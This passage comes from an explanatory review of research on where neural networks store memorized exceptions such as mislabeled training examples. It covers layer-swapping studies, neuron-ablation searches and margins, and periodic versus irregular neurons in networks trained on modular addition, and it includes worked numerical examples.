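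Early layers mattered more than late ones overall, which is the opposite of the 2021 claim. Studies of verbatim recitation by language models also mostly point to early layers. But in a 24-layer version of OPT, the middle layers mattered most.

Which layers mattered most also varied by task. Early layers were especially important for judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Later layers mattered more for sorting questions or news by topic. The tasks fell in largely the same order, from early to later layers, in all four models. The order also held when Dankers and Titov reduced the tasks with many classes to two classes each, so the number of classes doesn't explain it.

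Dankers and Titov calculated the average output of each class at every layer, then measured how far each mislabeled example's output had moved from the average of its true class toward that of its assigned class. The outputs usually moved gradually over many layers. In some tasks, the average mislabeled example was closer to its assigned class than to its true class after only a few layers, and in others only near the end.

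This crossing came later in tasks where the model did better on new examples. The rank correlation was 0.75 across all models and tasks, and between 0.72 and 0.94 within single models. Dankers and Titov conclude that the idea that early layers generalize and late layers memorize is partly right, and more accurate when the model has learned the rule better. With only 12 tasks, it's hard to tell whether good generalization causes the later crossing or both depend on some other property of the task.

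### Late answers from early weights

The 2021 readouts and the later interventions can both be right, because the layer where a wrong label becomes visible may not be the one whose weights produce it. Suppose a four-layer network has to label one particular 7 as a 3. After each layer, a positive score means "3" and a negative score means "7". The digit's shape always contributes −1. Layer 1 has learned to detect an odd smudge in this image and adds 0.1 in favor of "3". Each later layer triples the smudge's contribution, as it does with weak evidence from ordinary images.

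| After layer | Intact network | Smudge detector removed from layer 1 | Tripling removed from layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | +1.7 | −1 | −0.1 |

The only weights specific to this image are in layer 1, although a readout based on the score would place the exception in layer 4, where the answer changes from "7" to "3". Layer 3 is also necessary, because removing its tripling of weak evidence erases the exception. Retraining layer 3 on ordinary images would then restore the tripling, and the wrong label would return. If the smudge detector were removed from layer 1 instead, retraining that layer on ordinary images would not restore it unless classifying those images also required it.

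The example also shows why replacing early layers can work better than replacing late ones. Replacing layer 1 stops the evidence before later layers amplify it. Dankers and Titov saw a similar pattern when they replaced half of a model's layers with those of its twin. Replacing the bottom six layers kept the mislabeled examples near their true class in every task, but replacing the top six did so in only a few. In the other tasks, the examples had often moved to the wrong class before reaching the top six. Dankers and Titov's probes, which only read the outputs, also located memorization in later layers than swapping and retraining did.

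Maini and colleagues retrained individual layers of a ResNet-9 that had memorized wrong labels. For most layers, including early ones, the network still gave the wrong labels after that layer was retrained, so no single layer held a unique detector for most exceptions. The information was probably spread across several layers or duplicated in more than one.

An average over many examples can also hide where each one is stored. The losses of under 15% that Dankers and Titov measured are compatible with every exception depending on just one layer, with different exceptions in different layers, because replacing one of 12 layers would then erase about 8% of the wrong labels. This is unlikely for at least some tasks, where replacing either half of the model stopped most mislabeled examples from reaching the wrong class. Most of those examples must have depended on layers in both halves. Dankers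 and Titov acknowledge that they didn't trace individual examples, so some exceptions may still depend on only one or two layers.

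## Are individual exceptions stored in particular neurons?

Replacing whole layers can't show whether an exception depends on a handful of neurons within them, so Maini and colleagues searched for the neurons behind individual answers. They found that removing about five neurons usually stops the network from predicting a mislabeled image's wrong label. Those neurons may store the label, or the label may have only narrowly outscored the others, wherever the network stores it.

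### Searching for the neurons behind one answer

Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels and ran the search on 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled training images. For each image, it works like this:

1. Make five copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the network's outputs for them.
2. Rank all the neurons by how much they matter for this image's label but not for a random batch of other training images.
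3. Set the output of the top-ranked neuron to zero.
4. Repeat with the damaged network until its answer for the image changes.

The ranking in step 2 uses gradients, which is much faster than removing every neuron in turn. The score of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ is

$$\left[\nabla_{\theta_l}\left(\ell_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell_k\right)\right]_j,$$

where $\theta_l$ stands for the layer's weights, $\ell_i$ is the loss on the chosen image, and the sum runs over the $n$ images in the batch. Subtracting the batch's average loss steers the search away from neurons that the network needs for everything. The noise is there because tiny, carefully chosen changes can flip a network's answer, and the search might otherwise exploit such a quirk. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, whereas switching off a neuron is a large one, so the search may miss a smaller set of neurons that would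 also work.

Averaged over 30 training runs, clean images needed 15.7 neuron removals and mislabeled images needed 5.1. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than 10. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after the removals for a mislabeled image than after those for a clean image. The critical neurons were in much the same layers for both groups.

Maini and colleagues also used the neuron count to detect wrong labels, with an AUC of 0.89. If one mislabeled and one clean image are picked at random, the mislabeled one has the lower count about 89% of the time. Two older methods that don't examine neurons did about as well. One uses how late the network learns an example (0.87), and the other uses how soon it forgets the example when training continues without it (0.93). The neuron count may therefore mostly reflect how hard an example is to fit.

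### A thin margin instead of a small store

The prediction for a mislabeled image could be easy to flip because the rule already pushes it toward the true class. Suppose 60 neurons recognize cats, and each adds 0.1 to the score for "cat". For a correctly labeled cat, "cat" leads "dog" by 6 points, and all 60 neurons must be removed before the lead disappears.

Now suppose an image of a cat was labeled "dog" in training. The same 60 neurons still add 6 points to the score for "cat", so the network needs a higher score for "dog" to give the wrong label. Suppose it uses 80 other neurons, each of which adds 0.1 to the score for "dog" on this image. "Dog" then wins by 8 − 6 = 2 points, and removing 20 of the 80 neurons cancels its lead. The mislabeled image needs a third as many removals as the clean one, even though the exception depends on more neurons than the rule does. Maini and colleagues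 found the same ratio.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that mislabeled images have thin margins. There is some evidence that they do. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) measured how far a training image has to move, in pixel values, before the network's top two scores are equal. They tested simple networks on MNIST with 20% wrong labels and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 10%. In small and large networks alike, this distance was clearly smaller on average for mislabeled images than for clean ones. Theunissen and colleagues explain that a mislabeled image often has close neighbors with a different label, so the class boundary has to pass through the small gap between them.

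A short distance in pixels doesn't necessarily mean a small lead in the scores, since the scores might change very steeply near the image. The short distance could still affect the neuron search, which adds noise to the image. Noise is more likely to push an image toward or across a nearby boundary, which would weaken the wrong label before the search removes any neurons.

The search removed a third as many neurons for a mislabeled image as for a correctly labeled one, so one would expect the network to lose less accuracy on other images. About 90% of those other images were correctly labeled, so overall accuracy on them is a poor measure of whether the network still fit the other exceptions.

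Memorized examples don't always have thin margins. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) measured how far a language model's top choice for the next word leads the runner-up. In two models, the lead averaged 8.79 and 7.68 on memorized passages, roughly four times the lead on other passages. One possible reason is that a recited passage has no rule working against it. If so, the thin-margin objection applies mainly to exceptions that contradict a well-learned rule.

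### Telling the two apart

The most direct control would compare mislabeled images with clean images that have equally thin margins, measured on the same noisy copies. If both needed about five removals, the thin margins would explain the low count. If the mislabeled images still needed fewer, their support would be concentrated in fewer neurons.

Another control would remove random sets of five neurons from the same layers. If mislabeled images are easier to flip because their margins are thin, they should also be easier to flip this way. If the exceptions are instead stored in a few dedicated neurons, a random set would rarely include those neurons.

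It would also help to measure how much the scores change. In the invented example, removing 20 neurons only makes the scores for "cat" and "dog" equal, because the other 60 neurons that support "dog" remain. A twin network trained with the true label would score "cat" about 6 points higher than "dog". If a few neurons held the whole exception, removing them should restore most of that lead. Maini and colleagues report none of these controls. Their experiment shows that the network often needs a few particular neurons to output a wrong label, but not that those neurons store it.

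### Removing neurons at random

An earlier study ran a test similar to the random-removal control, but it compared whole networks instead of images within one network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with different fractions of the labels shuffled. They switched off more and more neurons in random order. Training accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true ones, though more shuffling did not always make it fall faster. The same happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they added random noise to all the neurons at once.

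Morcos and colleagues describe memorizing networks as more reliant on "single directions", meaning the output of one neuron or of a fixed combination of neurons. Their explanation is that a network storing many unrelated labels has to use more of its capacity, so removing a direction at random is more likely to remove something necessary. This is nearly the opposite of storing each label in a few dedicated neurons, where most random removals would not affect a given label.

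Small margins could also explain the result. According to *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), a network trained on random labels had much smaller margins than one trained on true labels, after correcting for the size of the weights. The correction matters because larger weights increase each neuron's contribution along with the margin. If the corrected margin is small, removing one neuron takes away a larger share of it.

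The number of neurons that a network can lose also depends on how it was trained. Morcos and colleagues trained some MNIST networks with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each training step. These networks lost little training accuracy until the share of neurons removed exceeded that fraction. Beyond it, accuracy fell much faster in networks trained on random labels than in those trained on true ones. The researchers suggest that a network can protect a memorized label by copying it to just enough neurons to survive the dropout. The number also depends on how neurons are removed, since holding a neuron at its average output did more damage than setting it to zero.

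### Exceptions with correct labels

Some researchers have looked for neurons that handle atypical images rather than mislabeled ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them shown against the matching background. A network can classify most of these pictures from the background alone, so a land bird over water is an exception to that rule. Zeroing the one to three neurons with the largest gradients changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points on the exceptions, but by at most 2.15 points on the ordinary pictures.

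The same objection applies here. Before any removal, the network correctly classified only 47.8% of the training pictures of land birds over water and 69.6% of those of water birds over land, compared with over 97% of the ordinary pictures. Many exceptions were therefore probably close to the boundary, where a small disturbance could change the answer. The network also correctly classified 35.7% and 57.0% of new pictures of these two kinds, so it hadn't memorized most of the exceptions it got right in training. One result from You et al. fits memorization better. Changing the selected neurons usually lowered training accuracy on the exceptions, while accuracy on new pictures of the same kinds stayed fairly stable.

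Another approach is to look for neurons that respond to one image much more than to the rest. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, gave each neuron the score

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average response to altered versions of the training image that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average response to all the other images. A neuron with responses of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every image scores 0.

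One experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-100 with one trained by self-supervision, which learns from images without labels. In the later layers of the ordinary network, most neurons were more selective for whole classes than for single images. In the self-supervised network, most neurons in every layer were more selective for single images, and atypical images produced the highest selectivity scores. This makes sense because the self-supervised network has to tell individual images apart, whereas the ordinary one only has to separate classes. The experiment had no mislabeled images, so it can't show how an ordinary network handles them.

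A neuron can respond strongly to one image without storing it. A detector for a rare feature, such as a striped beak, would respond most to whichever picture shows it best, even if the network had never trained on that picture. Wang and colleagues also found that the high-scoring neurons were useful in general. They removed 10% of the neurons in each layer of a self-supervised network trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how well a simple classifier could use its output:

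| Neurons removed | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.4% |
| Lowest scores | 62.6% |
| Random | 58.1% |
| Highest scores | 53.0% |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memorization helps the network generalize. Whether or not they are right, these neurons are not a separate store that one could remove without affecting the rest of the network. In the ordinary networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, a neuron's selectivity for a class also poorly predicted how much damage removing it caused. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10.

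*Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that in image generators, some single neurons affect several memorized prompts, and some strongly memorized prompts depend on many neurons.

### Are memorized examples like rows in a table?

If a network stored each exception in its own neurons, adding or deleting one exception might leave the others unchanged, as in a lookup table. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested whether memorized examples are independent in this way. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, with random labels, and with random pixels in place of the photographs. In the last two tasks, no rule connects images to labels, so the networks could only memorize.

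The 20 networks trained on each task differed only in their starting weights. With random labels, all 20 learned the same training labels but made increasingly confident and conflicting predictions on new photographs. This rules out one simple kind of lookup table, in which every network measures similarity the same way and gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. The features a network uses to recognize a memorized image must depend partly on its starting weights, so the neurons that matter for an image in one network may have no counterpart in another.

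Attri and Guth then varied the number of training images from 3,125 to 50,000. In a table with independent rows, the network should have to see each example equally often, however many others there are. Instead, the number of presentations per example fell as the dataset grew, even with random labels. With a fixed batch size, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ images roughly followed

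$$t_{95}=a+\frac{b}{n}.$$

The constant $a$ was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three tasks. With random labels and $b$ = 75,000, the formula gives about 59 presentations per image for the smallest dataset and 36 for the largest.

This looks as if unrelated examples help the network memorize each other, but it could also reflect a fixed start-up cost. Each update used 108 images, so an epoch had about $n/108$ updates. Multiplying the formula by this number gives a total of

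$$\frac{an}{108}+\frac{b}{108}$$

updates. The second term is about 700 updates whatever the size of the dataset, and it is nearly the same for all three tasks. The network may need these updates to develop usable features from its random starting weights, after which each example costs a constant number of presentations. A larger dataset spreads the start-up cost over more examples. On this reading, the examples share the preparation but may not help each other afterwards.

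Experiments with larger batches don't settle the question. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and training step size along with the dataset, the number of presentations still fell for random labels. For random pixels, the advantage disappeared on larger datasets, and the networks did not memorize everything within 100 epochs. But larger steps can make training unstable, and they saw irregular training with random pixels. They ran each setting only once, present the formula only as a summary of their measurements, and leave the mechanism unexplained.

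Memorizing more examples also takes a larger network. With $n$ random labels, the required width grew roughly as $n^{0.4}$, so ten times as many labels needed layers about 2.5 times as wide, or roughly six times as many weights. This doesn't show whether each label has its own weights, because a lookup table would also have to grow to hold more labels.

One way to test the start-up explanation would be to train a network on one set of randomly labeled images, then on a small new set. If the extra presentations are needed only for start-up, the new images should need about 35 each instead of 59.

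## Can the two be separated when the rule is known exactly?

Modular addition, the clock arithmetic from the experiments on learning order, has an exact rule, and researchers can write down weights that carry it out. They can therefore measure how closely each neuron of a trained network follows the rule before they test what the neuron does. This avoids much of the difficulty of studying an image classifier. Researchers can't tell by looking which of its weights recognize a cat, so when they switch off neurons, they have to judge from accuracy alone whether they removed an exception, damaged the rule or only changed a close decision.

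The network must add two hours, $a$ and $b$, on a clock with $P$ hours numbered from 0 to $P-1$, subtracting $P$ if the sum reaches $P$ or more. The exceptions are training answers that researchers have replaced with random hours.

With 113 hours, guessing is right less than 1% of the time on new questions. The closest thing to a duplicate of a new question is the same pair in reverse order, and if the training set contains half of all pairs, it includes the reversed pair for only about half of the new questions. Test accuracy near 100% is therefore strong evidence that the network has learned the rule.

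### Adding hours with cosines

The networks in these experiments mostly have one hidden layer. Neuron $m$ has an input weight $u_m(a)$ for every possible first number, an input weight $v_m(b)$ for every possible second number, and an output weight $w_m(c)$ for every possible answer. In the version that is easiest to solve, each neuron adds its two input weights and squares the total. The score for answer $c$ is then

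$$f_c(a,b)=\sum_m w_m(c)\,\bigl[u_m(a)+v_m(b)\bigr]^2,$$

and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found weights that solve the task. Each neuron has a frequency $k$, a whole number from 1 to $(P-1)/2$, and its weights rise and fall $k$ times around the clock. With $\theta = 2\pi k/P$, they are

$$u(a)=\cos(\theta a+\varphi),\quad v(b)=\cos(\theta b+\psi),\quad w(c)=\cos(\theta c+\varphi+\psi).$$

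The phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ shift the two input waves and vary randomly from neuron to neuron. The phase of the output wave is always $\varphi + \psi$.

To see why this works, write $A=\theta a+\varphi$ and $B=\theta b+\psi$. Squaring the neuron's total gives

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A-B)+\cos(A+B).$$

The last term contains the sum $a+b$. The output weight multiplies it by another cosine, and a product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of the angles plus half the cosine of their sum:

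$$\cos(A+B)\,w(c)=\tfrac12\cos\bigl(\theta(a+b-c)\bigr)+\tfrac12\cos\bigl(\theta(a+b+c)+2\varphi+2\psi\bigr).$$

The phases drop out of the first term on the right, but some combination of them remains in the second term and in every term from the other four parts of the square. Because the phases are random, those terms are positive in some neurons and negative in others, so they largely cancel when the network sums over many neurons. Each frequency therefore contributes a multiple of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/P)$.

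This cosine is 1 for the right answer, because $a+b-c$ is then either 0 or $P$. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from the next best one. With $k=1$ on a 113-hour clock, for example, the neighboring hours get 0.998. When the network adds one such wave for each of the 56 frequencies, the right answer gets 56 and every other answer gets −0.5, because all the waves peak together only at the right answer.

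A wider network can use the same frequencies but has more copies of each, with different phases, so the leftover terms cancel better. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compare this to a majority vote among noisy voters. They trained networks of 512 neurons to add on a 23-hour clock, using only correct answers. Every neuron settled on a single frequency, all 11 frequencies appeared, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly.

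There is also a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) studies networks that have at least $4(P-1)$ neurons, each of which squares the sum of its inputs. It proves that, among weights of a given overall size, those that give the right answers the largest possible lead have one frequency per neuron and together use every frequency.

Most networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero. Gromov found that the same cosine weights work with ReLU if the network is wider, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. A ReLU neuron's average contribution is again proportional to $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/P)$, and the chance of a wrong answer goes to zero as the network grows. The proof doesn't show that trained ReLU networks use exactly this solution.

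### A score for periodic neurons

If a neuron follows the rule, each of its lists of weights should be close to a single wave. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of weights as a sum of waves and gives the energy of each, which is its squared size. Let $s_j$ be the share of the total energy at frequency $j$. The inverse participation ratio, which Gromov borrowed from physics, is

$$\text{IPR}=\sum_j s_j^2.$$

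If $m$ frequencies share the energy equally, each has $1/m$ of it, so the ratio is $m\times(1/m)^2=1/m$. A single wave scores 1, two equal waves score 0.5, and an even spread over 56 frequencies scores 0.018. A neuron with 90% of its energy at one frequency and 1% at each of ten others scores 0.81 + 10 × 0.0001 = 0.811. The standard transform lists every wave twice, at frequencies $k$ and $P-k$. Counting both entries separately roughly halves the scores but hardly affects comparisons between neurons.

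### Removing the irregular neurons

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used this ratio to look for separate groups of neurons. They trained a network with 500 squaring neurons on a 97-hour clock. The training set had half of the 9,409 pairs, and about 1,650 of these (35%) had random answers. Without weight decay, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training answers, including the wrong ones, and new pairs. The digit classifiers, by contrast, memorized a smaller share of wrong labels but became clearly less accurate on new images.

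For each neuron, Doshi and colleagues averaged the ratios of its three lists of weights. The scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The researchers suspected that the high-ratio neurons carried the rule and the low-ratio neurons memorized the wrong answers, so they removed neurons one at a time in order of their ratio:

- When they started with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the wrong answers fell steadily, while accuracy on new pairs and on correctly labeled training pairs stayed high. Accuracy on the whole training set leveled off near 65%, the share of correct labels.
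- When they started with the highest ratios, accuracy on new pairs fell, while the network kept returning the wrong answers. Accuracy on correctly labeled training pairs fell sooner than accuracy on the wrong answers, so the network must have relied on the rule for at least some of those pairs.

This is a double dissociation. Doshi and colleagues ranked the neurons for removal by their weights alone, not by accuracy, so the result didn't come from searching for the most striking lesions. Thin margins might explain why the wrong answers disappear before the rule in one order of removal, but not why the rule disappears first in the other.

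Still, Doshi and colleagues found that without strong weight decay, the low-ratio neurons not only memorize but also help cancel the leftover terms from squaring. Removing them hardly affects test accuracy, because the right answer still has the highest score, but it does affect the loss, which depends on all the scores. The test loss moved in both directions as the researchers removed these neurons, because removal reduced interference from memorized answers but also weakened the cancellation. The paper's description of "distinct and independent sub-networks" is therefore too strong.

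They also looked at the scores that networks gave to all 97 answers on a few wrongly labeled pairs. The scores peaked at both the wrong label and the true sum. In the network without weight decay, the peak at the wrong label was higher, so the network output the memorized answer, but the peak at the true sum shows that it had also computed the rule's answer.

### Weight decay, dropout and batch normalization

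Doshi and colleagues then tested three common training techniques. All three could make the network ignore wrong answers, but the neurons that remained depended on the technique.

With moderate weight decay, the network reproduced some of the wrong training labels and gave the true sum for the rest. With three times as much, it gave the true sum for nearly all the mislabeled examples. Test accuracy was then 100%, but training accuracy was only about 65% because correct answers to mislabeled examples counted as errors. During training, such networks first fitted all the labels, then abruptly stopped reproducing the wrong ones, as one would expect if storing the exceptions now added more to the weight penalty than it took off the training loss. With still more weight decay, the network learned the rule but later lost it too, as its weights shrank toward zero.

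Networks trained with more weight decay had fewer low-ratio neurons and more high-ratio ones. Doshi and colleagues describe this as weight decay converting memorizing neurons into generalizing ones, but their histograms compare separately trained networks, so they can't show whether individual neurons changed roles.

When the researchers removed neurons from the network with moderate weight decay, starting with the high-ratio ones, its accuracy on the wrong answers rose. The network had stored some wrong answers that it didn't return, because the neurons that carried the rule outweighed them.

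Wang, Yao and colleagues found a similar sequence in 2,000-neuron networks that used a smooth variant of ReLU. The networks trained on 80% of the pairs on a 113-hour clock, with 10% of the labels random. As weight decay increased, they went from fitting both the correct and the random labels to fitting only the correct ones, and finally failed to train. Without weight decay, though, they memorized everything and got none of the new pairs right, whereas Doshi and colleagues' network had learned the rule. The loss function may explain this difference. Wang, Yao and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss based on probabilities, while Doshi and colleagues mostly used squared error. Doshi and colleagues also found that networks trained with cross-entropy needed more regularization when some labels were wrong.

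Wang, Yao and colleagues also measured which examples made the neurons' weights grow. For the 100 most periodic neurons, the growth came almost entirely from the correctly labeled pairs. This evidence from training supports the link between periodic neurons and the rule, which Doshi and colleagues had tested by removing neurons.

Networks trained with dropout also had more high-ratio neurons. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. The rule needs at least one neuron for each of 48 frequencies, so a network of 500 neurons can have about ten for each and loses little when dropout switches some of them off. They argue that memorized answers are less redundant. Very strong dropout kept the network from learning the rule and from memorizing all of the wrong answers.

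Batch normalization rescales each neuron's output to a standard average and spread within a batch, then multiplies it by a learned factor. It left the low-ratio neurons in place, even in networks that returned none of the wrong answers, but gave them smaller factors than the high-ratio neurons. The absence of wrong answers was partly due to the small batches, which made networks ignore more of them even without normalization. It isn't known whether the low-ratio neurons still contained the wrong answers.

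### Keeping one frequency per neuron

Liu and Lu studied much noisier data and found the opposite. Their network had learned the rule, but its output didn't show it. They used the 113-hour clock, with half of the pairs for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Their networks had between 17 and 4,097 ReLU neurons and trained for 200,000 epochs. Up to 80% of the training labels were wrong. At that level, the training set had about 5,100 wrong answers and fewer than 1,300 correct ones.

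Networks that were wide enough to fit every label gave more right answers on new pairs as they became wider. Even so, at high noise their test accuracy was poor. Liu and Lu suspected that the rule was hidden under the memorized answers, so they split every neuron's weights in two:

1. They took the Fourier transform of the neuron's output weights and found the frequency with the most energy.
2. They kept only this frequency in the output weights and in both lists of input weights. These parts of all the neurons made up one network.
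3. They put everything else, the residual, into a second network of the same width.

The network of dominant frequencies had near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The residual network still returned most of the wrong labels but contributed little on new pairs.

As with the readouts from hidden layers, we need to check whether the filter itself supplied the rule, because it forces each neuron into the shape of the known solution. The filter only keeps one wave per list and doesn't adjust the phases. If the output phase weren't the sum of the two input phases, the useful term would cancel along with the leftovers, so filtering an untrained network should give answers no better than guessing. Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately matched the formula, though less closely when more labels were wrong, and training must have produced this match.

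The network can still learn the rule with so many wrong labels because their effects on the weights largely cancel. This is also the usual explanation of why image classifiers learn the rule first. Wang, Yao and colleagues calculated how random labels affect the early growth of periodic weights, assuming small weights and a smooth activation function. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels is random, the average push toward the rule is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ but keeps its direction, so a fifth of it remains when 80% of the labels are random.

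Liu and Lu also changed the activation function after training. They replaced ReLU with squaring, or with a reversed ReLU that flips the sign of negative totals and outputs zero for positive ones. In both cases, test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and the network returned fewer wrong labels. The cosine solution explains why the network still follows the rule after the reversal. Changing the sign of a cosine is the same as shifting its phase by half a turn. Reversing a neuron therefore shifts both input phases by half a turn and their sum by a full turn, so the sum still matches the output phase. A memorized answer lacks this symmetry because it depends on which neurons are on for one particular pair, and the reversal switches those off and the others on.

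Filtering also worked for subtraction and for networks with squaring neurons. It even improved networks trained without wrong labels, so it removes more than memorized exceptions. In a transformer, Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the final layer's weights. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, and test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training pairs fell slightly, to 98.1%. The separation was clearly less complete than in the two-layer networks.

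### Why the split is not exact

Although the dominant and residual weights in each neuron add up to the original weights, the outputs of the two networks don't add up to the original network's output, because a neuron's computation isn't a sum of separate effects.

Suppose that for some pair of hours, the dominant part of a ReLU neuron's total input is 2 and the residual part is −3. In the intact network, the neuron receives −1 in total, so it outputs 0. In the filtered network, it outputs 2. The residual switches off a neuron that would otherwise have contributed to the rule's answer, and neither of the two separate networks contains this interaction.

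The two parts also interact when the neuron stays on. Suppose the dominant part supplies 2 of the neuron's input total and 1 of its output weight, and the residual supplies 1 of each. The intact neuron contributes 3 × 2 = 6. Separately, the dominant part contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the residual 1 × 1 = 1. The remaining 3 comes from products that mix the two parts. The filter therefore shows that the dominant frequencies are enough to produce the rule and the residual is enough to produce most of the wrong labels, but in the intact network the wrong answers may also depend on the mixed products.

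The residual is also very large. A list of 113 weights can be described by its average and 56 waves, each with a size and a phase, for 113 numbers in total. The filter keeps one wave, or 2 of these numbers, and leaves the other 111 in the residual. Liu and Lu therefore located the rule much more precisely than the exceptions, which they traced only to the residual as a whole.

### Choosing whole neurons instead

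The filter works only if the researcher knows that the rule consists of waves. Liu and Lu therefore tried to separate the network by selecting whole neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had. They ranked neurons either by the inverse participation ratio of their output weights or by a new measure, neuron strength, which doesn't assume any waves:

$$\text{strength}=\max|w|\times\phi\bigl(\max|u|+\max|v|\bigr).$$

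Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and each maximum is the largest absolute weight in that list. For example, a ReLU neuron with maxima of 0.8 and 0.7 in its input weights and 0.5 in its output weights has a strength of 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75. This is the most the neuron could add to any answer's score on any input.

To find neurons for the rule, they started with the highest-ranked neuron, added the others in order, and kept the set with the best accuracy on the correctly labeled validation pairs. To find neurons for memorization, they started from the bottom of the ranking and added neurons until the set returned a required share of the wrong labels.

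Neurons with a high ratio usually also had high strength, and the two rankings worked about equally well for addition. Selecting neurons by either ranking improved test accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering the whole network did. Filtering the selected neurons helped further, so they must have contained some interference. But this still worked less well than filtering all the neurons, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule.

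On multiplication, ranking by the ratio did not noticeably help, while ranking by strength helped considerably. When $P$ is prime, multiplication turns into addition if we write every nonzero number as a power of a suitable base. On a 5-hour clock, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents. A neuron could follow the multiplication rule with weights that are periodic in the exponents but look irregular in the usual order of the numbers, and ranking by the ratio would miss that neuron.

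### How separate sets can share one rule

In wide networks, the neurons that Liu and Lu selected for the rule didn't overlap with those they selected for memorization. This can be true even if, as they concluded, the rule is spread across the whole network.

In an invented example, a network has 4,000 neurons. A thousand strongly periodic neurons each add 3 points to the right answer's score. The other 3,000 each add 1 point and also hold most of the corrections for the wrong labels. Each group contributes 3,000 of the rule's 6,000 points.

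The first group can answer most new questions by itself, because its 3,000 points outweigh the little interference it contains. The second group can return the wrong labels by itself, because on those pairs its corrections outweigh its 3,000 points. A search would therefore find two sets with no neuron in common, one for each job. But discarding the second group would also remove half of the rule. Filtering works better than selecting either group, because it keeps the points from all 4,000 neurons and removes most of the corrections.

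The search finds neurons that are enough for a job, but not necessarily all the neurons that take part in it. Sets that don't overlap are also easier to find in wide networks. If a few hundred neurons are enough for each job, 4,000 neurons can easily contain a separate set for each. It would help to know how often random sets of the same size could do the same jobs.

### Where the two studies disagree

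In the studies by Doshi and colleagues and by Liu and Lu, one hidden layer fitted both the rule and a large number of exceptions. The periodic part of the weights encoded the rule, and fitting the wrong labels depended mostly on the rest of the weights. The two groups also agree that weight decay favors the rule.

They disagree about whether neurons are the right units to separate. Doshi and colleagues conclude that researchers can identify the memorizing neurons and remove them. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule and the exceptions are entangled within neurons, and that removing neurons can recover only part of the rule. Their main experiments differ in several ways:

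| | Doshi and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 500 | 17 to 4,097 |
| Activation | squaring | ReLU |
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Wrong or random labels | 35% | up to 80% |
| Test accuracy before removal | near 100% | poor at high noise |

The last row probably explains much of the disagreement. Doshi and colleagues started with a network that already got nearly all new pairs right, so they only had to show that removing neurons erased the wrong answers without harming the rule. Liu and Lu had the harder task of using removal to recover a rule that the memorized answers had overwhelmed. When a network has a surplus of neurons that follow the rule, removing the weaker ones does little harm. At 80% noise there is no surplus, so the traces of the rule in the discarded neurons matter.

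The activation function may also matter. Liu and Lu found that test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain width in networks with squaring neurons but kept improving in ReLU networks. When Doshi and colleagues increased the width from 500 to 5,000, ReLU networks improved a lot and squaring networks got slightly worse. Nobody has varied the activation, loss and noise level one at a time to see which determines how far the neurons specialize.

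A direct test would apply Liu and Lu's filter to the low-ratio neurons that Doshi and colleagues removed. If the dominant frequencies of those neurons produced correct answers to new questions, the memorizing neurons would hold part of the rule even in the network that seemed neatly divided. If their accuracy was no better than chance, the division between neurons would be real at moderate noise and break down as noise increases.

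Neither method carries over easily to images. Doshi and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on MNIST with wrong labels, and weight decay again made it give the true digits for mislabeled images. But they had no equivalent of the inverse participation ratio for digits, so they couldn't sort the network's neurons into those that followed the rule and those that memorized the wrong labels.

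## How does an exception override the rule inside the network?

Doshi and colleagues' modular addition network computed the true answers to the mislabeled sums they examined, but it scored the memorized answers higher. A network could do this in at least two ways. It might have a separate path that recognizes the training example and supplies the memorized answer, or it might process the example along the same path as every other input, with small changes that give the memorized answer the higher score.

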